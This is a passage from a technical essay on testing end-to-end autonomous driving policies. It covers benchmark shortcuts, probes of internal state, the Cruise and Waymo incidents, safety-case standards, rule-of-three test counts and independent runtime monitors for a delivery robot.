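| VAD, blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| VAD, reported speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |
| VAD, reported speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 |

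A network that gets no information about other cars does about as well as the camera-based planners on the first two measures, which were the usual ones at the time. When VAD was given blank images, it detected no objects, but its planned paths hardly changed. Li and colleagues describe its planning as largely unaffected, which fits the distances. But collisions rose by about 60% and road-edge crossings by half, so the cameras did help in ways that the average distance barely reflects.

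The results with altered speeds are weaker evidence of a shortcut. A planner whose speed input is halved should plan a shorter path, unless it can infer the true speed from the images.

Li and colleagues added the road-edge measure. It separates Ego-MLP from UniAD because staying on a curving road requires information about where the road goes. A rule can therefore reveal missing knowledge of the state if obeying it requires that knowledge. But a planner can do well on this measure by hardly moving, as the last row shows. An optional step in UniAD that steers planned paths away from other road users reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51%, but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

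### What newer benchmarks count

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark built on recorded drives, scores more than imitation. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) lists collisions, drivable area, traffic lights and progress among the parts of the score that many planners now learn to predict, but still classes NAVSIM as open-loop. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 routes in CARLA. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses its records of collisions, ignored red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route.

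Closed-loop tests do expose the ego-status shortcut. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which recreates real intersections in simulation, UniAD had a driving score of 77.6 and VAD 62.3. AD-MLP, which uses no cameras and was the basis for Li and colleagues' Ego-MLP, scored only 29.0. This ranking is the reverse of the one by distance in the table above, although the networks and their training are not exactly the same.

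A closed-loop benchmark can still leave out part of the state. *DriveE2E* uses roadside sensors that cover the whole intersection, including road users that the recording car's cameras never showed. Removing these road users raised VAD's score to 65.9 and UniAD's to 78.5. A simulation built only from a car's own recordings would lack those road users, so it would be easier than the real intersection.

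A driving score can also leave out a rule. *DriveZero* (2026) trained policies for nuPlan, whose score doesn't count traffic-light violations. Adding a reward for stopping at red lights cut the violation rate from 3.88% to 2.03% in scenes where the human driver had complied. But all six of the policy's nuPlan scores fell, so a developer choosing by those scores would have kept the version that ran more red lights.

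Open-loop results are still common in 2026. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) introduces a planner that uses a single front camera and compares it with others on recorded drives from Waymo. Its average distance from the human's path is 1.40 m, against 1.48 to 1.50 m for three other planners. Differences this small are weak evidence of which planner would drive best. To guard against the ego-status shortcut, the researchers feed the car's past motion and route command into the network only through one starting vector, which the network must then combine with information from the image.

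### Other vehicles inside the network

Few researchers have looked for a state model inside end-to-end driving policies. Gagvani and colleagues (2026) and Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) each believed their study of such policies was the first of its kind.

The closest counterpart to the Othello experiments uses simpler policies. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines one policy trained to imitate recorded drivers, another trained by trial and error in simulation, and SMART, a model that predicts traffic. All three receive vehicle positions as numbers instead of images. The data for the first two exclude scenes with traffic lights.

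Linear probes predicted which of 64 grid cells another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. The probes did better on the networks' activations than on the raw inputs, so the networks had computed something about where other vehicles were going. Most of the gain came from simple cases such as driving straight. The grid is also coarse. In the collision analysis, each cell is 12.5 metres across, or about three lanes, so a car that stays in the next lane may fall in the same cell as one that cuts in.

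The probe's signal for nearby vehicles became strong only in the last second before simulated collisions. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies attend to the critical vehicle too late. But this analysis covers only runs that ended in a collision, so it leaves out any runs in which a policy recognised the danger early and avoided a crash. The result may help explain why these crashes happened, but it doesn't show how early the policies usually recognise a danger.

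They then edited the networks' representations of other vehicles, in some scenes to make a vehicle's predicted path cross the policy's own and in others to correct a wrong prediction. The planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the policy trained in simulation, and 40 of 64 for SMART. This is evidence that the networks use their predictions of other vehicles. However, a second probe decoded the planned path, so the test doesn't show what the car would have done. As in the board games, the result also needs a comparison with random edits.

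The policies also seem to use other vehicles in the wrong way. When the researchers removed every other vehicle from a scene, the policies left the road more often and made less progress, even though the task should have been easier. Empty roads were probably unfamiliar because the training data consist mostly of traffic, and the policies may have used other cars as a clue to where the road goes.

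Gagvani and colleagues studied a planner that receives camera images. They used an image editor to change traffic lights and stop signs in photographs, while keeping the car's past motion and route command the same. Some features inside the planner responded consistently to these changes, and strengthening individual features gradually changed the planned braking or steering. The researchers could also recover the route command from groups of features with 98.3% accuracy, but this is less impressive because the command is one of the planner's inputs.

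The image, alone or in combination with the other inputs, accounted for about a third of the variation in the features. The rest came from the route command and past motion. These shares depend on the inputs tested, which were three commands and two motion histories for each image.

The clustering and input analyses concern features from the last block of the network, just before it turns its activations into possible paths. As with late edits to robot policies, a feature at this point could mean "brake" rather than "the light is red". Motzkus and Bernhard also edited their planners late, just before the planners score candidate paths. Suppressing features associated with errors made the planners better at avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights, but it did not show whether those features represent the scene or the action. An edit earlier in the network that changed only the represented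 colour of the light would be more informative, especially if the car then braked at junctions and not elsewhere. No one seems to have made a comparable edit for a hidden pedestrian or for right of way.

### Perception outputs, memory and practice

Developers have tried to make the state explicit. UniAD and VAD learn from labelled data to output the positions of road users, the layout of the road and a planned path. An engineer can check these outputs, but they aren't an implicit state model because developers trained the network to produce them. The planner also might not use them. VAD's planned paths hardly changed when its object detection failed completely.

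Liang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of UniAD, VAD and a third planner, DriveTransformer, to predict whether the car would crash or break a rule within two seconds. For DriveTransformer, the probe gave a moment before a failure a higher risk score than an ordinary moment 83% of the time, compared with 72% for a monitor that checks whether successive plans agree. At a threshold that raised false alarms in 5% of ordinary frames, or about three seconds in every minute, the probe warned of half the failures, no more than the other monitor did. The activations therefore contain signs of danger that the planner failed to act on or no longer could. This result doesn't show whether those signs include the position of a particular pedestrian.

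A planner needs some form of memory to account for hidden road users. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows a scene where another vehicle hides a road user from the car. The SparseDrive planner drops the hidden road user from its representation and plans a path across the route that this road user then takes. BeyondSight keeps an estimate of the hidden position and leaves more room. This is a single example, but it shows a state error leading to a dangerous plan, and a score for visible objects would miss that error.

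Closed-loop training gives a policy practice at recovering from its own mistakes. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies it to pedestrians who emerge from behind an obstacle:

1. The simulator renders the camera images from the car's current position.
2. The policy plans a path, and the car follows only the first half-second of it.
3. A rule-based expert supplies the path that the policy should have planned from there.
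4. The simulator renders new images from the car's new position, and the policy later trains on all the corrections.

In terms of the earlier formula, this teaches the policy to correct its offset instead of copying a driver who never has one. The method depends on realistic images and a good expert. The training set excludes events in which the expert does not pass the pedestrian's crossing point within 15 seconds, so the hardest cases may be missing.

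Large-scale simulation lets a policy learn mostly from its own driving. The policy that Jeon and colleagues trained this way covered 99% of the distance to its goals and had far fewer collisions than the imitation policy. But in its few collisions, its signal for the other vehicle also came mainly in the last second.

### A misread crash and a stopped bus

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise's car braked, hit her and stopped. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that November, the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The recall covered 950 vehicles and updated the software so that a car would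 remain stopped after a similar crash. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Pulling over is often the right thing to do after a minor side impact, which is how the software had represented the crash. It was wrong in this case because a person was under the car. The software's error was about the state, so a test of whether the car pulls over correctly after a side impact would not have revealed it.

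The Waymo case is harder to diagnose. American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the signals end. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo updated its software by 17 November 2025 and announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. The violations continued, and the district had counted 23 by late January 2026, Blad reports.

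The National Transportation Safety Board has published preliminary findings on one violation, from 12 January. Waymo's car was the first to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, so at least part of the error came from a person. Land Line reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

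In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA described cars that pass a bus after first slowing or stopping. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The company had earlier said that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision, and that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. If so, the share of their actions around school buses that are legal may be close to 100%, even with dozens of violations.

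A car that stops and then drives on may have lost track of the signals or received wrong information about them. It may also have represented them correctly and applied the wrong rule, for example by treating the bus like a stop sign, where a brief stop is enough. A log of what the software represented when the car moved off would help separate these explanations.

Neither case tests the representations of an end-to-end policy. Cruise traced its error to a separate collision-detection subsystem, and the published findings on Waymo describe what its cars did without analyzing a network's activations.

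## What the evidence can support in a safety argument

Safety engineers explain why they think a machine is safe in a document called a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The claim states what is safe, where, and how safe. The evidence might be a record of test drives, and the argument explains why those drives support the claim. A safety case can fail even if its test results are accurate, because the argument may not connect them to the claim.

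### A faulty argument

A legality score invites an argument like this:

1. In tests, the policy chose a legal action almost every time.
2. Therefore it has a correct model of the state.
3. Therefore it will choose legal actions in situations that nobody has tested.
4. Therefore its actions in those situations will be safe.

A high score for choosing legal actions doesn't show that a policy models the state if the constraints rule out few actions. This is why the Connect-4 guesser scores well without using the history. A high score also doesn't show a state model if many states have the same set of legal actions. Manhattan's 4,516 intersections have only 104 distinct sets of legal turns, so a network can represent the wrong location and still choose a legal turn.

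A state model doesn't guarantee legal actions in new situations either. The model may be correct only for the histories used in the tests, which may have been unrepresentative. A probe may have decoded a state that the policy doesn't use, as with the robots that encoded the word "milk" but fetched the ketchup. Or the policy may have a correct map but lose track of its position, as the Manhattan network trained on random walks did on long rides.

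Finally, a legal action can be dangerous. A car may legally pass a queue of cars outside a school at the speed limit, although a child could step out between them. The United Nations' draft rules for automated driving treat legality and safety as separate requirements. According to a letter from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, one clause forbids the system from causing collisions and another requires it to obey traffic rules.

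A safety case could leave out any claim about a state model. If the tests are a random sample of the situations the policy will meet in use, the results are enough to estimate its failure rate, whatever is going on inside the policy. The difficulty is that this takes many tests.

### Rare hazards and the rule of three

Let $H$ be a hazard, such as a cyclist hidden by a parked van, and let $F$ be a failure. Then

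$$P(F)=P(H)\,P(F\mid H)+P(\text{no }H)\,P(F\mid \text{no }H).$$

Suppose the hazard occurs in 1 of 10,000 decisions, and the policy fails in 20% of those and never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is $0.0001\times0.2=0.00002$, so its legal-action accuracy is 99.998%. A policy that failed every time the hazard occurred would still score 99.99%. In a test of 10,000 randomly drawn decisions, that policy would have a 37% chance of a perfect score, which is the chance that the sample doesn't contain the hazard.

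It is more informative to test the hazard directly. If the policy fails in a share $p$ of hazards, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1%, a tester needs enough cases that a policy with a 1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

$$0.99^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1.$$

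So 299 cases are enough. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so $n\approx 3/p$. This is called the rule of three. After $n$ independent cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$.

Random sampling would take about 3 million decisions to produce 300 hazards. Staging the hazard avoids nearly all of that work, but testers must know what the hazard is and be able to reproduce it realistically. They must also allow for failures, and a plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 cases to support the same claim. If the developer retrains the policy after a failure, strictly speaking the count should start again, because the earlier cases tested a different policy.

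The trials' independence also matters. Suppose a tester runs 30 trials at each of ten crossings, and whether the policy fails depends entirely on the crossing. The 300 trials then count as only ten independent cases, and a perfect result shows only that the policy fails at fewer than about 26% of such crossings.

### How far a car would have to drive

The classic statement of this problem is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from RAND, an American research institute. They asked how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, about 12.5 years.

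That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Testing injury rates takes fewer miles because injuries are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three gives about 3.9 million miles without an injury. This is also a best case, since Kalra and Paddock expected some injuries in practice. They concluded that test drives alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths or injuries to show safety, and that developers would need other methods.

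Their calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its record on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, describes a different approach, which is to estimate how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. According to the post, this is more realistic because nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first, but strong claims remain hard to prove.

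An engineer's confidence after testing depends heavily on their confidence beforehand. Suppose a policy either never fails in a hazard or fails in 1% of hazards. Each hazard without a failure multiplies the odds in favour of "never" by $1/0.99$, so 100 of them multiply the odds by about 2.7. That raises 90% confidence in "never" to 96%, but 50% confidence to only 73%. Starting from 50%, it takes about 320 hazards without a failure to reach 96%. Good evidence about how the policy works could raise the starting confidence. But the engineer would have to justify the 90%, and for the reasons above, a legality score can't do that.

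### What the standards require

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that operate without human supervision, is organised around the safety case. The latest edition listed in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) is the third, from March 2023. The standard's scope includes misleading sensor data, biased training and test data, and inaccurate simulations, any of which could make a high score unrepresentative. It describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

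ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise from a system's functional shortcomings, even when no part has broken down. Misreading a scene seems to be such a shortcoming. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 21448 and the older standard on hardware and software faults as insufficient for highly automated vehicles, and uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap.

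ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), describes properties of AI systems that can support a safety claim. It covers data quality, design measures that limit failures, and testing methods. It concentrates on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an example with an object detector. A detector outputs part of the state, so a tester can compare its output with the real scene. An end-to-end policy may output only a path, which makes it much harder to tell whether it has represented the scene incorrectly.

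The United Nations rules take the form of a UN Regulation, which governs the approval of vehicles in countries that apply it, and a Global Technical Regulation, which each participating country considers for its own law. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Countries can still block the UN Regulation if more than a fifth of them object within the six months set by a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July.

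Both sets of rules require a safety case, an audited safety management system, and monitoring once the vehicles are on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which collects the drafts and meeting reports, lists simulation, track tests and road tests as the required kinds of validation. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

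The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports safety cases but objects that the draft sets no thresholds for passing. It notes that the draft requires a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" but doesn't define how to measure this, nor does it say how many foreseeable scenarios a manufacturer must cover. A manufacturer can use the rule of three to calculate how many cases to test for one hazard, but not to decide how many hazards to include.

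The published scopes and summaries of these documents don't call for evidence about a network's internal representations, though individual clauses may leave room for it and a developer is free to include it in a safety case. The UN text describes itself as performance-based and "technology neutral", which fits poorly with a requirement to probe a particular kind of network. When regulators discussed the question, a Russian expert proposed treating AI as ordinary software, with no design requirements of its own, and leaving the risks to audits, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that France's expert stressed transparency and the need to check that such systems work properly at a September 2022 meeting.

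### Whether to look inside the policy

The case for relying on behaviour alone starts with the fact that machines hurt people through what they do, whatever they represent. A hazard test applies equally to a neural network, a lookup table and a hand-written program. It doesn't require a company to hand over its network, which matters to carmakers, who already worry that a safety case could expose trade secrets. It also doesn't depend on interpreting a probe. Even when a probe reads a network's activations correctly, the network can still act wrongly. Chess networks have made illegal moves while their activations encoded a board that ruled those moves out.

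Internal evidence is also easy to misread. Probes can decode board positions from chess networks, but researchers still disagree about whether the networks use that information. Regulators would have to settle such disputes about driving systems, which are far more complicated, and no one has established how accurate a probe must be before it predicts safe behaviour on the road.

The case for adding internal evidence is strongest for situations that behavioural tests can't cover. No company can stage every hazard or wait for hundreds of deaths to measure a death rate, so every safety case for a widely used car has to extend its claim beyond the tested situations. Knowing how a policy chooses its actions gives some reason to extend the claim to some untested situations and not others. For example, the Manhattan network trained on shortest routes showed little sign of a usable map. Anyone who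 knew this would have expected it to fail after a detour, however high its legality score.

Internal evidence can also help testers decide where to look for failures. The random-walk network's location signal became weak late in long rides. Testers who had noticed this could have concentrated on those rides and found many more failures for the same effort.

At present, using a probe to decide where to test is easier to defend than using it to justify fewer hazard tests. A failure found with a probe's help is real even if the testers misunderstood the probe. But if they run fewer hazard tests because the probe is accurate, any mistake about what it means becomes a mistake in the safety case. A developer who wants credit for internal evidence should therefore show that it predicted failures in earlier tests.

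### Matching tests to claims

| Test | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legality score on ordinary histories | Illegal actions are rare in situations like those tested | Rare hazards, and whether the policy models the state |
| $n$ staged hazards without a failure | The failure rate in this hazard is below about $3/n$ | Other hazards, and how realistic the staging is |
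| Adversarial search | A failure exists, and certain histories produce it | How often it will happen in use |
| Pairs of histories | The policy treats the same state alike and different states differently | Whether errors come from a wrong model or from poor use of a good one |
| Probe | The activations contain information about the state | Whether the policy uses it |
| Intervention | The policy uses the decoded state to choose its action | Whether that state is correct when a hazard occurs |
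| Supplying the correct state | Some failures came from losing track of the state | What caused the remaining failures |
| New task that depends on the state | Earlier training produced something reusable | Whether a failed transfer means that the model is missing |
| Closed-loop test | The policy can recover from its own errors and still make progress | Events that the simulator or test track leaves out |

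### A delivery robot at a crossing

A delivery robot travels along the pavement towards a crossing without traffic lights. It sees a cyclist coming up the road. By the time the robot reaches the kerb, a parked van hides the cyclist. The robot acts legally if it waits until the cyclist has passed.

Suppose this hazard occurs in 1 of 10,000 crossings and the robot sets off too early in 20% of those. A fleet of 100 robots that each make 50 crossings a day would meet the hazard about every two days and fail about every ten, yet its legality score would be 99.998%. Gathering 3 million crossings would take the fleet 600 days, and it would endanger cyclists throughout.

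The developer could claim more narrowly that, at crossings of this kind in daylight, when a parked vehicle hides an approaching cyclist, the robot sets off too early in at most 1% of cases. About 300 staged cases without a failure would support this claim. Most could be simulated, and some could be run on a closed track using a soft dummy on a bicycle. For each case, testers should choose a new crossing, parked vehicle position and cyclist speed at random. They should also count completed crossings when the road is clear, since a robot that never moved would pass every hazard test.

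Comparing pairs of histories would test whether the robot remembers the cyclist. In both, the robot arrives at the kerb and receives the same images of the van. In one it saw a cyclist earlier, and in the other the road was empty. If it waits only in the first case, it must have used its memory. If it waits in both, it may simply have learned to be careful near vans. That is just as safe for this cyclist, but it is not evidence that the robot tracks hidden cyclists.

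If the robot remembers the cyclist, a probe might decode the cyclist's position while the van hides the cyclist from view. Erasing that position from the activations should make the robot set off, and inserting it when the road is empty should make the robot wait. A random edit of the same size should do neither. If the robot fails in some staged cases, testers could repeat them while giving it the cyclist's correct position. In the cases where it then succeeds, it probably failed the first time because it had lost track of the cyclist.

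These internal tests could change which cases testers choose, though they wouldn't replace the 300 cases. Suppose the decoded position of a hidden cyclist fades after four seconds. The most dangerous combination would then be a slow cyclist and a long van, and a set of cases in which the cyclist always reappears within three seconds would not test it. The adversarial search should also start with that combination.

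The staged cases and the internal tests would not support a claim about a car reversing out of a driveway. That claim needs its own cases. The UN Regulation may not help the developer decide what else to test, since it probably doesn't cover a pavement robot. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and two classes of light vehicle. UL 4600 is a better guide because it also covers other autonomous products.

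Even a successful test leaves a sizeable risk. At a failure rate of 1%, the fleet would still set off in front of a hidden cyclist about once every 200 days. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 staged cases without a failure. The developer could instead add a safeguard that works whether or not the policy remembers the cyclist.

### Limits that do not depend on the policy

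A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a policy's proposed actions while the machine is operating and can block them. An independent safety limit, such as a maximum speed that the policy can't override, is simpler. Neither requires the policy to have a correct model of the state.

The draft UN rules require a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a "road safety agent" directs otherwise, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian because its software misclassified the crash and made the car pull over. To follow a fixed rule to stay put, the software would need to detect only that a collision had happened, not what type it was.

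For the delivery robot, a monitor could forbid it to leave the kerb unless the sensors can see that enough of the road is clear. If the road is $w$ metres wide, the robot moves at speed $v$ and traffic moves at up to speed $u$, the distance it has to see is at least

$$d=\frac{uw}{v}.$$

Crossing a 7-metre road at 1.5 metres per second takes 4.7 seconds, and a vehicle at 30 mph covers about 63 metres in that time. If the van hides any part of those 63 metres, the monitor treats that part as occupied and the robot waits. The policy therefore doesn't endanger anyone even if it retains no information about the cyclist. However, the robot may have to wait until the van leaves or find another place to cross.

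The monitor also depends on correct information, including its sensors' range and whether anything is there, and on an assumption about car speed. A car at 40 mph covers about 83 metres during the crossing and could hit a robot that had checked only 63 metres. But the monitor needs fewer and simpler facts than the policy would need to track every road user, and engineers can test them separately.

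If the policy fails in 1% of hazards and the monitor independently misses 1% of those failures, the combined failure rate is 0.01%. Engineers might hope to support that figure by testing each component on a few hundred cases, instead of testing both together on 30,000. But if both rely on the same camera and low sun blinds it, the monitor might miss half of the policy's failures, and the combined rate would be 0.5%, or 50 times higher. The monitor therefore needs different sensors from the policy where possible, and it needs testing in the conditions that make the policy fail. According to GlobalAutoRegs, amendments proposed in June 2026 would have manufacturers describe how a system responds to failures, including its backup modes, redundancy and use of diverse systems.

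A monitor could also read the policy's activations, but it would then depend partly on the component it is supposed to check. The Othello detector that needed no labelled violations had an AUROC of only about 0.68, and it used later moves to judge each one, so its warning would come too late for a robot entering a road. An earlier warning that the policy has stopped tracking something could still be useful at the kerb, where a false alarm would delay the robot by a few seconds.

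Stopping in the middle of the road may be the most dangerous thing the robot can do, so the monitor should make its check before the robot leaves the kerb. The safety case needs separate evidence about what the robot does if a vehicle appears after that.
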